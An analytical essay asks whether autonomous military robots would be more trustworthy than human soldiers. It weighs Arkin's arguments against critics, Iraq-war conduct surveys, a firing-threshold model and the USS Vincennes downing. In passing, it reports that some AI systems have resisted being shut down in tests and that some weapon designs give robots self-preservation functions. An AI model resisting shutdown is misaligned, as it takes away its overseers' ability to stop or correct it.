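# Would Autonomous Military Robots Be More Trustworthy than Human Soldiers?

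## The question and what is being compared

An autonomous military robot, also called an autonomous weapon, is a machine that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Since the late 2000s, roboticists, lawyers, philosophers and diplomats have argued over whether anyone should trust such a machine with decisions that soldiers now make. For example, a stranger might walk towards an armed sentry at a checkpoint at dusk, holding something in one hand, and keep walking after a warning. The stranger may be a farmer who did not hear, or may have a bomb. The sentry, whether a tired twenty-year-old soldier or a tracked robot with a camera and a machine gun, has a few seconds to decide whether to shoot.

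The roboticist Ronald Arkin argues in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* that machines could eventually behave better than soldiers because they would lack human failings such as fear, anger and the urge to save one's own life. The political scientist Charli Carpenter, writing on the blog Duck of Minerva in 2014, replied that the same untrustworthy humans would still command the robots, which would serve whatever ends their makers and commanders had. In a passage Carpenter quotes, Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty against autonomous weapons, also warned that an abusive leader who had them would no longer have to fear that troops might refuse orders.

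### Autonomy and the loop

Christof Heyns's *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2013) set out much of the vocabulary that people still use. Heyns was the United Nations' expert on unlawful killing and reported to its Human Rights Council. He called on all states to halt the testing, production, transfer and use of autonomous weapons until they had agreed on an international framework, and he put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted to deploy them. But he granted that robots would typically not kill out of revenge, panic or prejudice, and that they would not deliberately make civilians suffer "unless specifically programmed to do so". Much of the disagreement between Arkin and Carpenter is about that exception.

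The definition of an autonomous weapon was already widely accepted when Heyns wrote, and both the US Department of Defense and Human Rights Watch had endorsed it. A UN group of government experts used nearly the same wording in its September 2026 report, although states still disagree about borderline cases.

People usually describe a human's role in an attack by their place in a "loop" of sensing, deciding and acting. With a human in the loop, the machine at the checkpoint sends what it senses to an operator, and only the operator can fire. With a human on the loop, the machine picks its target and fires by itself, but a person watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, the machine fires without any human input.

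"On the loop" supervision can give a human less control than the term suggests. Heyns pointed out that a machine may act far faster than its supervisor can, and on information the supervisor cannot access, so the human is out of the loop in practice. Human Rights Watch had taken the same view in 2012, when it counted weapons with very limited supervision as fully autonomous.

Arkin explains in a footnote that he uses "autonomy" as roboticists do, to mean the ability to pick out and engage a target without further human help once someone has assigned the task. This does not imply free will, and Heyns too warned against reading moral agency into the word. He did distinguish autonomous weapons from automatic machines such as household appliances, which run in settings their makers could foresee. Autonomous weapons operate in open environments, and Heyns thought their actions might ultimately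 be unpredictable, especially when they meet other autonomous systems.

Even when nobody is in or on the loop, people remain in what Heyns called the "wider loop". They programme the ultimate goals and decide when to switch the weapon on and, if necessary, off. The weapon turns those goals into tasks and carries them out. At the checkpoint, somebody chose the road, drew the line that strangers may not cross, and decided what the machine does when it cannot classify something it detects. Carpenter's argument is about these people, while Arkin's is mostly about the few seconds in which a soldier would be afraid.

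### Distinction and proportionality

The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, governs conduct in armed conflict. This debate is mostly about two of its rules.

Distinction means that an attacker may aim at combatants and other lawful targets but never at civilians, and may not attack indiscriminately. The sentry may therefore target the bomber but not the farmer. The rule also protects soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight, so a uniform alone doesn't make someone a lawful target. In many current wars, the fighters wear no uniform, and the sentry has to guess people's intentions from their conduct.

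Even when a target is lawful, proportionality requires the attacker to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the expected military advantage before attacking, and to hold back if the harm would be excessive. Suppose the stranger does have a bomb, but a full bus has stopped a few metres behind. There is no fixed formula for weighing the passengers' lives against the military advantage of attacking. As Heyns observed, a target's value changes during a conflict, and lawyers apply the rule using ideas such as good faith, common sense and what a reasonable commander would do.

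Heyns thought that whether a machine could follow both rules depended on the setting. A weapon set only to return fire on a traditional battlefield might comply, but one that had to tell a civilian carrying a large piece of metal from a combatant in plain clothes might not. Some of the experts he cited suggested that commanders make the proportionality judgement and leave other parts of the decision to the machine.

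If the checkpoint belongs to a police force in peacetime, the law is stricter, and a killing that would be lawful in battle could be murder. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) explains that force must be necessary and proportionate, and that lethal force is a last resort for protecting life.

### Whose trust, and in what

Reliance means counting on something because its behaviour is predictable. An army can rely on a minefield because it explodes under almost anyone who steps on it, and for the same reason nobody would call it trustworthy. Trust, as the word is used here, means counting on an agent because of its values and reasons as well as its track record. Philosophers dispute whether a machine can be a proper object of trust at all. The distinction matters when circumstances change, because a clean record under one set of orders is weak evidence of behaviour under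 another. A sentry who cares about not killing farmers gives some ground for confidence under both.

Who is doing the trusting also matters. A commander wants a sentry that carries out orders and does not shoot a returning patrol. Some commanders doubt that AI can do even this. *'Robots don't bleed'* (Kottasová, Tarasova-Markina and Butenko, CNN, April 2026) reports that Mykola Zinkevych, who leads a Ukrainian unit of ground robots, asks how anyone can be sure that an AI will tell friend from foe. He wants a human to make every final decision.

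The farmer on the road, by contrast, wants a sentry that will spare civilians even if its commander would rather it did not. An obedient machine is only as reassuring to the farmer as whoever gives it orders, so the same machine can deserve its commander's confidence but not the farmer's. The army's own public also has to consider that the checkpoint may one day stand in its own streets. Heyns repeated a remark that robots do not question their commanders or stage coups. That may comfort a government, but citizens who count on soldiers to balk at firing into a crowd have reason to be alarmed.

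### The terms of a fair comparison

It is easy to compare the trustworthiness of robots and soldiers unfairly. Both should be judged on the same task. A gun that shoots down missiles over the open sea rarely encounters civilians, so its record is weak evidence of how a machine would perform against infantry in a town. Arkin claims an advantage for robots only "under comparable circumstances". Comparing performance on the same task still doesn't account for how often force is used, and armies that risk no soldiers may use it more readily. Heyns noted that each conflict could then kill fewer people while total deaths still rose.

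Robots should be compared with soldiers as they actually behave. Arkin draws on a 2006 report from the US Army Surgeon General's office, which surveyed soldiers and marines serving in Iraq. About 10% reported mistreating noncombatants, by hitting or kicking them or damaging property when there was no need. Fewer than half said they would report a team member for unethical behaviour. A robot that makes mistakes could still behave better than this. Heyns said that proponents compare robots with the people who would otherwise decide, whose conduct is "not always a very high standard".

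A comparison with real soldiers should use real robots. Arkin instead compares the recorded conduct of real troops with machines he hoped research would one day produce, and he wrote that it was too early to tell whether the effort would succeed. A low standard may also overlook how well soldiers can behave. Human Rights Watch concedes that soldiers violate rights, "sometimes egregiously", but answers that people can and do uphold them every day. Heyns worried about a machine built never to fall below the legal minimum but unable to rise above it, since some soldiers show more mercy than the law demands.

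The robot and the soldier should also be compared under the same orders, and Carpenter thinks the usual argument goes wrong on this point. She wrote that its proponents seem to compare the robot with the average soldier "whose state wants her not to commit war crimes". Under such a state, the main danger is the own-initiative violation, a breach of the law of war that nobody ordered and that results from fear, anger, gain or error. Under a government that wants civilians dead, the danger is the ordered crime, which a superior commands or the state adopts as policy. A robot might do better than the soldier on own-initiative violations and far worse on ordered crimes, so comparing them only under lawful orders cannot show which is more trustworthy.

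The comparison should also separate competence from motive. Competence includes telling a telephone from a grenade in bad light and reacting quickly. Motive matters when the object can't be identified. Heyns gives the example of a soldier who is unsure about a stranger and may shoot at once from the instinct to survive, while a robot could go closer and fire only after the stranger fires. The robot would do this because somebody had chosen to risk the machine before the stranger, and somebody else could choose otherwise. Arkin expects better conduct from robots partly because of their sensors and processing speed, which are matters of competence, and partly because they lack anger and the instinct for self-preservation, which are matters of motive. Trust depends on motive, because better sensors make a weapon more accurate for any purpose, including a massacre.

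### Military robots in late 2026

Weapons that can fire by themselves already existed in 2013. Heyns's examples from that year include the US Navy's Phalanx gun, which automatically detects, tracks and engages incoming missiles and aircraft, and Israel's Harpy, which finds and destroys radar emitters. He also described Samsung Techwin robots, very similar to the sentry at the checkpoint, which used infrared sensors to detect targets in the demilitarised zone between North and South Korea. Humans operated them, but they had an "automatic mode".

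The war in Ukraine has since put many armed robots on the ground. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month* reports that Ukrainian ground robots carried out more than 25,000 supply, evacuation and combat missions in August 2026. In April 2026 President Volodymyr Zelensky announced that ground robots and drones had for the first time taken an enemy position without infantry and without Ukrainian losses, and that the Russians there had surrendered. He gave no exact location or scale. In The Moscow Times' *Zelensky Says Kyiv Seized a Russian Position With Drones and Robots* (2026), the Ukrainian analyst Ivan Stupak guesses that the position was small and secondary.

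Those machines do not seem to have chosen any targets. Kottasová and colleagues describe what may be the same operation, which Zinkevych dates to the summer of 2025. Two Russian soldiers came out with their hands up and surrendered to robots and drones that a pilot was steering from miles away, and Zinkevych says nobody fired a shot. The reporters say his claim that it was a historic first is hard to corroborate. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) reports that operators still control most ground robots remotely, and that what autonomy the robots have tends to serve particular tasks, such as highlighting enemy positions. Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive* describes one Ukrainian company's system that uses thermal and other cameras to help operators detect people at longer range.

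A larger attack followed in the autumn. Ukraine sent 28 ground robots with grenade launchers at Russian lines near Lyman, again under remote control and without infantry, according to a Russian-language report, 24 Канал's *Первый в истории штурм с использованием исключительно роботов* (2026). Russian drones defeated them, according to Axe's *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (2026).

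The evidence of machines choosing whom to kill is thinner and comes from aerial drones. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) relays an unconfirmed report that Ukrainian drones tested in a "Terminator mode" near Chasiv Yar around mid-2024 killed Russian soldiers with no human oversight. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), citing The New York Times, reports that a Russian drone with an experimental AI targeting system killed three civilians near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. Ukrainian investigators who examined the wreckage believe they can prove that Russia lets AI choose the final target, but they work for one side in the war, so their finding needs some caution. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026)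 adds that the drone hit a wall on its way to the petrol station and that the debris killed the civilians.

Hitting the wall was a failure of competence. People in the wider loop decided to launch the drone, and its operators gave it a direction before the software took over. The maker of its computer may have had no say in that decision. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, notes that the computer was an Nvidia minicomputer, which is not on sale in Russia but is available through resale markets.

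The surrender to the remote-controlled robots complicates the argument about trust more than it first appears, because the pilot was as safe from the two Russians as any machine could be. Remote control already removes the operator's need to shoot in self-defence and keeps human judgement in the loop, so Arkin's case for full autonomy has to rest on what an army would gain by also removing the operator. The practical pressure to do that comes largely from the weakness of the control link, since the enemy can jam a radio signal and a blast can cut a fibre-optic cable.

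## Self-interest, fear and anger

Arkin does not expect robots to behave perfectly in battle, only better than soldiers, so that fewer civilians die. He gives six reasons:

1. A robot does not need to protect itself, so it can hold fire when it is unsure what it has detected.
2. It can carry sensors that people lack, such as radar that penetrates walls.
3. Its designers can leave out emotions that cloud judgement, such as fear and anger.
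4. It can avoid "scenario fulfilment", the tendency under stress to fit new information to what one already believes.
5. It can combine information from many sources faster than a person can.
6. In a mixed team it could monitor everyone's conduct and report violations, which might make the soldiers behave better.

Only self-preservation and emotion concern motive. The rest are mostly about competence, and a robot could monitor soldiers without carrying a gun.

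Arkin also lists causes of war crimes that military and historical writers have proposed. Some are feelings, such as a desire for revenge after heavy losses or pleasure in killing. Others come from the organisation, such as poor training, unclear orders and pressure for a high body count. A second list, of reasons why people kill civilians, includes revenge and the belief that the killing helps to win the war. Arkin writes that these forms of thinking are "alien to current artificial intelligence efforts". That is fair for revenge, but a commander who wants a high body count needs only a machine with loose targeting rules. Removing emotion therefore helps mainly with violations that soldiers commit on their own initiative.

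### A life to protect

The soldier at the checkpoint may die if he or she holds fire and the stranger turns out to be hostile. Arkin thinks this danger pushes soldiers to shoot before they know whether someone is a threat, whereas an expendable robot could wait for the stranger to fire. Armies teach soldiers to accept some risk to protect civilians, but, as Arkin notes in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, some find this hard. In the Army's 2006 survey of US troops in Iraq, only 25% of soldiers and 24% of marines said they would risk their own safety to help a non-combatant in danger, according to the advocacy group Human Rights First.

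A simple formula shows how much the lack of self-interest could matter. Let p be the chance that the stranger is hostile. Let H be the weight on the losses that follow from holding fire against an attacker, and K the weight on killing a civilian. Holding fire is a mistake only if the stranger is hostile, so its expected cost is p × H. Firing is a mistake only if the stranger is a civilian, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × K. Firing has the lower expected cost when p × H is greater than (1 − p) × K, which rearranges to:

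p > K / (H + K)

The right-hand side is the firing threshold. Firing is the better choice when the stranger is more likely than this to be hostile. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

| Sentry | H | K | Fires when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldier who values own life and a civilian's equally | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| Frightened soldier | 30 | 10 | 25% |
| Angry soldier | 10 | 2 | 17% |
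| Expendable robot | 1 | 10 | 91% |
| Expensive robot | 5 | 10 | 67% |
| Expendable robot guarding ten soldiers | 101 | 10 | 9% |
| Expendable robot whose designer cares little about civilians | 1 | 1 | 50% |

Fear raises H and anger lowers K, so both make a soldier quicker to shoot. An expendable robot would need to be 91% sure that the stranger was hostile before shooting, while the calm soldier needs to be only 50% sure. The formula may understate the robot's advantage because it leaves out the option of moving closer to learn more, which a soldier can't do without risking death.

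The advantage shrinks if the army places a high value on the robot, and it almost disappears if the robot is guarding people. In the table, a successful attacker would kill all ten soldiers behind the robot. A human sentry guarding the same ten would have an H of 110 and a threshold of 8%, nearly the same as the robot's. Many real checkpoints protect a base, so this case is probably common.

Caution also costs the army money, even when no soldiers are at risk. Suppose that a hundred strangers approach over several months, and that each has a 30% chance of being hostile. The frightened soldier would shoot at all of them, including about seventy civilians. The expendable robot would hold fire every time, and attackers might destroy about thirty robots. The army would have to keep replacing them, and might eventually raise H to save money. Because the robot's caution is a setting, somebody can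 change it without the farmer on the road knowing.

Some designs have included self-preservation. In the first year of a research project for the US Army, Arkin and Moshkina's *Lethality and Autonomous Robots* described an autonomous robot that might decide to use lethal force either to support its mission or for its "own self-preservation". Müller's *Autonomous Killer Robots Are Probably Good News* (2016) quotes a description of Taranis, a British prototype combat drone that needed authorisation from mission command to engage a target but could also defend itself against enemy aircraft. A self-defence function makes sense for a costly aircraft, but it gives H a high value again. Designers also can't assume that a machine has no drive to preserve itself just because they didn't intend it to have one, since some AI systems have resisted being shut down in tests.

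A defender of Arkin could reply that a setting is better than an instinct because a government can inspect the setting and forbid changes to it, but can't effectively order a soldier not to be afraid. This is an advantage if the designers write the threshold as a rule. The advantage is weaker if the machine learns from examples when to fire, because there may then be no labelled H or K to inspect.

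The remote crews of armed drones offer a partial test of how much self-preservation matters. They sit thousands of miles from the people they kill and risk almost nothing, so if Arkin's first reason is right, they should be unusually careful. But Arkin says the abuse of Predator and Reaper drones is well documented, and cites 2010 press reports that faulted their operators for civilian deaths in Afghanistan. He also worries that distance lets people pretend they are not killing human beings. In terms of the formula, distance may lower K as well as H. The reports didn't compare the crews with infantry doing the same task, so this evidence only suggests that removing the danger isn't enough to make someone careful, and that something also has to keep K high.

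### What troops in Iraq reported

Arkin's main evidence that soldiers behave badly is the 2006 survey. According to the Department of Defense's *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings* (2008), the Army Surgeon General's office set up the survey at the request of the commanding general in Iraq, and the team worked there from 28 August to 3 October 2006. The survey was mainly about mental health. Harben (2007), in *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released*, reports that the team questioned 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines, held focus groups, and for the first time asked about ethical conduct, at the request of commanders who wanted to improve training. HuffPost reported that, according to officials, they had picked the units exposed to the most combat. The rates for all US forces in Iraq may therefore have been lower.

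Troops with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely as those with low levels to be among the 10% who reported mistreating non-combatants. The same was true of troops who had seen a lot of combat and of those who screened positive for a mental health problem. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect, and 17% of each group agreed that all non-combatants should be treated as insurgents. About 40% would allow torture to save a comrade's life. 55% of soldiers and 40% of marines said they would report a fellow soldier or marine for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant.

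These figures are limited evidence in favor of robots. The questions on mistreatment covered damaging property and hitting or kicking people, so the answers don't show how often frightened soldiers shot civilians at checkpoints. Respondents also had to decide for themselves what was "not necessary". Some may have hidden what they had done for fear of punishment, in which case the true rates were higher. The questions about torture and reporting measured attitudes, which may not match what people do.

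In *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings*, the U.S. Army's acting surgeon general said that anger was a normal reaction to seeing friends killed, and that the troops who had these thoughts did not act on them. She credited leadership and training. Far more troops did approve of torture than admitted hitting anyone. But a tenth of the troops admitted mistreating people or damaging property, so her claim that nobody acted on these thoughts is hard to reconcile with the survey.

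The Army asked similar questions again in 2007. *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) compares the answers from the two years, then compares surveys of a brigade in Iraq before and after it received ethics training. In August 2007, 397 of the brigade's soldiers replied. The training ran between December 2007 and January 2008, and another 421 of its soldiers were surveyed about three months later. The table gives percentages for soldiers only, not marines.

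| Answer | 2006 survey | 2007 survey | Brigade before training | Brigade after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insulted or cursed at non-combatants | 37% | 34% | 30% | 21% |
| Damaged property when not necessary | 13% | 14% | 14% | 5% |
| Hit or kicked a non-combatant when not necessary | 6% | 6% | 6% | 3% |
| Would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent person | 44% | 41% | 42% | 64% |
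| Would report a comrade for mistreating a non-combatant | 36% | 34% | 36% | 59% |

The 2006 column doesn't quite match the original report's figures. It shows 44% of soldiers willing to report an injury or killing, while the original shows 55%, and its 13% for property damage alone is higher than the original's 10% for all mistreatment. Comparing numbers within the table is safer than mixing the two sources.

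In the training, officers and sergeants spent only 60 to 90 minutes with small groups of their own soldiers, discussing clips from war films such as *Platoon* and *Black Hawk Down*. Afterwards, far fewer soldiers reported damaging property, although they had by then seen more combat. The fall in reported hitting and kicking, from 24 soldiers to 14, was small enough to be chance. The study also had no untrained control group, and soldiers who had heard their leaders condemn such conduct may have been less willing to admit to it. Warner and colleagues think this unlikely, because the survey was anonymous and came months later. They add that longer time in Iraq was associated with worse conduct across the country, so they would have expected the brigade's conduct to get worse.

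This weakens one step in Arkin's argument. He concludes that it is unrealistic to expect normal people, even when trained, to obey the law of war amid the horror of battle. If a short discussion can cut one kind of misconduct by more than half, robots should be compared with better-trained soldiers, and training is available now. But even after the training, a fifth of the soldiers had insulted or cursed at non-combatants and a third would not commit to reporting a killing, so there is still room for a machine to do better.

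Warner and colleagues also examined which soldiers had mistreated people. At first, soldiers who screened positive for post-traumatic stress disorder seemed to have about four times the odds of doing so. That difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for combat exposure and other factors, and combat was the only significant predictor left. Only 28 soldiers had admitted mistreatment, though, so the analysis could easily have missed other predictors. The researchers did not test anger in the same way, but it might also be partly a marker of how much combat a soldier has seen. Soldiers who fight more tend to spend more time among civilians, and so have more chances to mistreat them. The researchers do mention veterans who describe uncontrollable rage after losing a close comrade, so anger probably explains some of the abuse, but the surveys can't show how much would disappear if nobody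 got angry.

### Mercy, horror and remorse

Emotions also stop people from killing. A soldier may recognise a stranger's fear, or think of a brother at home, and wait a moment longer before shooting. In the formula, feelings like these raise K. A designer who removes every emotion loses this restraint along with the anger.

Arkin's own article contains some of the evidence for such restraint. He cites a US Army study from the Second World War in which about 400 men described their part in a battle. Although 80% had a chance to fire at enemy positions, only 15% did. He also cites a study of the Korean War in which half of the F-86 fighter pilots never fired their guns. Arkin uses these numbers to show how hard it is to make people fight, but they might also show that most people are reluctant to kill. Both readings are uncertain. Later historians have doubted that the wartime interviews were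 systematic, and a man who keeps his head down under fire may be terrified rather than merciful. In any case, the targets were armed enemies whom the men were allowed to shoot.

Warner and colleagues found more direct evidence of restraint. Before the training, 34 of the 397 soldiers said they had seen a member of their unit treat a non-combatant brutally, and 20 said they had stopped a comrade from mistreating one. The second number may be too high, because the survey was anonymous and people like to remember stepping in. But it suggests that soldiers often restrain each other, which a count of violations alone doesn't show.

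Horror at killing can persist even when the killing was lawful. Ethics and Armed Forces (2025) retells the case of a US marine named Nik, who shot a 12-year-old Afghan boy who was firing at him and his comrades. Nobody blames him, yet he cannot get over it. His horror did not stop him from firing, and perhaps it should not have. Still, people who know they will have to live with a killing have a reason to make sure it is necessary. But living with it can do soldiers serious harm, and Arkin counts the psychological damage of war as a further failing of the present system.

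Arkin's defenders can answer that the farmer doesn't need the robot to feel mercy, only to hold fire as often as a merciful person would. A designer could try to achieve that by setting K high, which should work in the situations the designer foresaw. It is less clear that it would work when a soldier would respond to something nobody had thought to list, such as the stranger carrying a sick child and being too distracted to hear the warning. Arkin himself seems to think emotion could be useful to a machine. He says it remains unsolved how a robot should adapt after breaking a rule, and he expects the solution to involve "reflective and affective processing". He and Moshkina also planned to ask the public whether an emotional component would benefit a military robot.

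Soldiers also differ from each other and from day to day, whereas robots running the same software would all have the same threshold. A good setting would remove the worst soldiers' behaviour but also the best soldiers' mercy. This may be worthwhile if a small minority does most of the harm, as the surveys suggest for physical abuse. With a bad setting, the robots at every checkpoint would make the same mistake, and replacing one with another the next day wouldn't help.

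The researcher Heather Roff rejects the whole comparison in Duck of Minerva's *Ethical Robots on the Battlefield?* (2017), a reply to a philosopher who said that robot soldiers could easily be more ethical because they would not be afraid. Roff points out that about 90% of troops in the 2006 figures did not report mistreating anyone, during some of the deadliest fighting in decades and against insurgents who hid among civilians. She thinks the usual summary gives soldiers too little credit and asks about good conduct that the survey could not count.

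Her correction is useful, but it goes too far in places. She says that 53% of soldiers and marines agreed that non-combatants deserve dignity and respect, but the figures were 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines. She also counts everyone who did not agree with a statement as disagreeing with it, although many may have been neutral. And a well-behaved majority may not be enough to protect civilians, who usually encounter soldiers in groups. If each soldier independently had a 6% chance of having hit or kicked a non-combatant, a squad of ten would have about a 46% chance of including at least one who had. This is a rough estimate, because offenders probably cluster in certain units.

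Roff's other objections concern the machines. She wrote that the most advanced AI systems were about as intelligent as an ant, which is no longer a reasonable description. Her argument about values holds up better. People disagree about the right action in hard cases, so designers can't simply specify it, and a machine that learns from human conduct may copy human failings. She argues that if a machine learned that rape was an effective way to punish a population, it might commit rape and feel no remorse. Removing anger from the machine would not help, because the abuse would come from the goal and the examples people gave it. Her argument shows how much depends on the rules a robot is given, though it does not refute Arkin's narrower claim that a robot with good rules would not break them out of rage.

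### How good a robot has to be

In *Robots and Respect*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow describes two rounds of argument between Arkin and the critics. In the first, Arkin claims that robots could outperform soldiers, and critics answer that robots can't reliably tell a rifle from a folded umbrella, or know whether an armed man is a fighter in places where men carry guns as a matter of honour. In the second, Arkin suggests adding an "ethical governor", software meant to keep the weapon within the rules, or letting a human supervisor step in. Sparrow finds both inadequate. For example, he thinks a machine that can't be trusted to make ethical judgements can't be trusted to know when it needs help with them.

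In the second round, Arkin has two stronger replies. One is to use robots only where civilians are rare, such as in submarine warfare, and Sparrow agrees that they might be more reliable than humans in some such settings. The other is that robots only have to do better than actual soldiers, whose record in Iraq was poor. Sparrow thinks this is arguably the wrong standard. A soldier who negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants can't justify it by pointing out that others kill three. People may reasonably demand perfect compliance from soldiers, even though they seldom get it, because soldiers are able and free to comply. On this view, sending out a machine that will predictably kill some civilians unlawfully is defensible only if the total number of deaths is all that matters.

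Müller's discussion of responsibility contains a possible reply. He argues that society demands only "due care" from engineers and drug companies, even when lives are at stake, and accepts that a few bridges will collapse and a few patients will die of side effects. If a robot kills fewer civilians than soldiers would, and its makers have tested it carefully, the remaining deaths might be accidents of this kind. But patients generally take a drug because they expect it to help them, while the farmer did not ask for a checkpoint. Sparrow makes a related point about a claim that civilians in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred drone strikes to operations by the Pakistani army. He says they may well have been right to, but a choice between two threats to one's life is coerced and doesn't justify either of them.

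The farmer would still be better off with the safer sentry if there had to be one. Sparrow's argument is more about whether the army may put a machine there at all, and Arkin's is more about which sentry would kill fewer people, so both can be partly right.

Arkin's evidence also comes from a different kind of war than the one he has in mind for robots. The survey covered troops fighting insurgents among civilians, where soldiers had many chances to do harm out of fear or anger. Yet Arkin writes that ethical robots are not a short-term goal for counterinsurgency, and expects them to work alongside soldiers in narrow situations in wars between states. He also supports a moratorium until the technology can meet international standards. Removing fear and anger would help least at sea, where there are few civilians to mistreat, and most at a village checkpoint, where identifying people is hardest.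 Even a threshold of 91% protects the farmer only if the machine estimates p accurately. A machine that feels no fear or anger will still fire if it is wrongly 95% sure that his hoe is a rifle.

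## Perception, memory and reports

If the sentry at the checkpoint shoots the stranger, an investigator will ask what the stranger was holding and whether he raised it. The answer depends on what the sentry perceives, stores, recalls and reports. A soldier may miss the stranger's hand while watching his face, forget parts of what happened, remember the hand as higher than it was, or leave out a detail that would get a friend into trouble. A machine may mistake a hoe for a rifle, overwrite its recording, retrieve the wrong file, or send a summary that doesn't mention a broken loudspeaker.

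Arkin thinks robots would perceive and report events more reliably than soldiers, because they need not distort new information to fit existing beliefs and could report violations they observe. As an example of people distorting information, he cites the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser whose crew's account of seven minutes differed greatly from its computer records.

### The downing of Iran Air Flight 655

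On 3 July 1988 the Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship had Aegis, a system of radars and computers that can track many aircraft at once. The crew were fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. One of the ship's guns had jammed, and the ship turned hard at 30 knots so that it could use another, which added to the tension in the control room. The airliner had just left Bandar Abbas, an airfield that military aircraft also used. It was flying towards the ship and did not answer radio warnings. The captain, Will Rogers, decided to fire about three minutes and forty seconds after learning of a possible threat.

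The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compares the crew's testimony with the ship's data tapes, which recorded the aircraft's track and the buttons operators pressed.

| | Crew's reports and recollections | Ship's tapes |
|---|---|---|
| Identification signal | A code that Iranian F-14 fighters used | Only a code that any aircraft can send |
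| Path before the shot | Descending | Climbing all the way |
| Altitude around launch | 6,000 to 8,000 feet in several accounts | 12,950 feet |
| Speed | 445 to 450 knots | 385 knots |

The mistake about the signal began as an error of perception, caused partly by an instrument. An operator had set a device to query aircraft near Bandar Abbas and left it set to that area for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on, so it may well have picked up a military aircraft on the ground. The operator announced an F-14, and the airliner kept that label although the signal never came back.

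The mistake about altitude was at least partly one of memory. One supervisor remembered the aircraft at 7,800 feet. The investigators concluded that he had remembered a real altitude from the wrong moment, because the airliner passed through 7,800 feet as it fell, 33 seconds after the first missile hit. Another operator gave the same figure and said he could not get it out of his mind. Two operators remembered the aircraft descending by the time it was 20 nautical miles away, but the ship's own radio warnings had given its altitude as 7,000 feet, then 9,000, and then 10,000 at 20 nautical miles.

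### Scenario fulfilment

Rogers relied on what people told him about the altitude because the large display in front of him could not show it. The crew member who passed on tactical information called out a falling altitude whenever the circuit was free, and was reportedly yelling by the end, although his own console should have shown the altitude rising. A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist, whom the investigators consulted after the hearings, suggested that this was scenario fulfilment, meaning that he was convinced a fighter was attacking and unconsciously distorted the data to fit. Rogers's main air-defence adviser could have checked the report by glancing at a console but passed it on. The adviser later said that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people".

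Prior beliefs can reasonably affect a judgement, but in scenario fulfilment they also distort what the observer perceives. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the crew put the odds of an attack at 4 to 1 before considering altitude. If an airliner is five times as likely as an attacker to be climbing at that point, seeing a climb should cut the odds to 4 to 5, a 44% chance of an attack. If an attacker is five times as likely as an airliner to be descending, seeing a descent should raise the odds to 20 to 1, or 95%. In scenario fulfilment, a crew that expects an attack perceives the climb as a descent and counts it as new evidence of an attack, so it arrives at 95% instead of 44%.

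A machine that takes altitude straight from the radar would avoid this loop, but it would still start from whatever odds its designers or commanders gave it. US forces in the Gulf had guidance to label all aircraft coming from Iran "unknown assumed enemy", and a robot cruiser would presumably have received the same guidance.

The investigators wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had used only the system's data. This is good evidence for Arkin, who cites a 1991 article by the political scientist Scott Sagan to argue that scenario fulfilment contributed to the disaster. But the senior officers who reviewed the inquiry disagreed about how much the false report mattered. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought it may have been pivotal. The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff doubted this, arguing that an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked,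 and that without the F-14 label the crew would have kept treating it as "unidentified assumed hostile". He also noted that Aegis was never meant to identify types of aircraft. If he was right, a machine with perfect altitude data might have fired too.

Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* describes how the captain of the USS Sides, a nearby frigate with less advanced equipment, saw the aircraft climbing and correctly judged it to be an airliner. He assumed that the Vincennes had a better picture from its Aegis radar, so he did not send his assessment.

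Scenario fulfilment may not be the right explanation. The investigators also thought that the crew member might have read out the aircraft's range, which was falling, and that others might have heard it as altitude. The Naval History and Heritage Command gives a third explanation, that the computers had changed the airliner's track number and given its old one, 4474, to a US Navy jet. When Rogers asked about 4474, he got accurate information about the jet instead of the airliner, and the jet was descending at 450 knots. *The Vicennes incident*, a Naval Postgraduate School paper, examines the same possibility.

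The timeline in the 1988 inquiry offers some support for the third explanation, although the inquiry ruled out a different mix-up, in which two aircraft share one number at the same time. About two minutes before the launch, an operator called up track 4474 for five seconds. That aircraft was flying at 448 knots, almost exactly the speed the crew later remembered. If that explanation is right, stress may have mattered less than a computer that changed a label without people noticing. Replacing the crew with robots would not necessarily solve this problem, because robots that share tracks with each other would also have to keep labels matched to objects.

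### What troops remember under stress

The Vincennes is a single case, with no calmer crew for comparison. Military survival schools come closer to an experiment. They prepare troops for capture by holding them in a mock prison camp and interrogating them, so researchers can check their memories against who the interrogators really were. *Accuracy of eyewitness memory for persons encountered* (Morgan, Hazlett and colleagues, 2004) found that only 30% of participants picked the right person from a line-up after a high-stress interrogation, against 62% after a low-stress one. *Study Finds High Risk of Error in Eyewitness Identification* (Death Penalty Information Center, 2025) reports that officers who were absolutely positive were right no more often than those who expressed some doubt.

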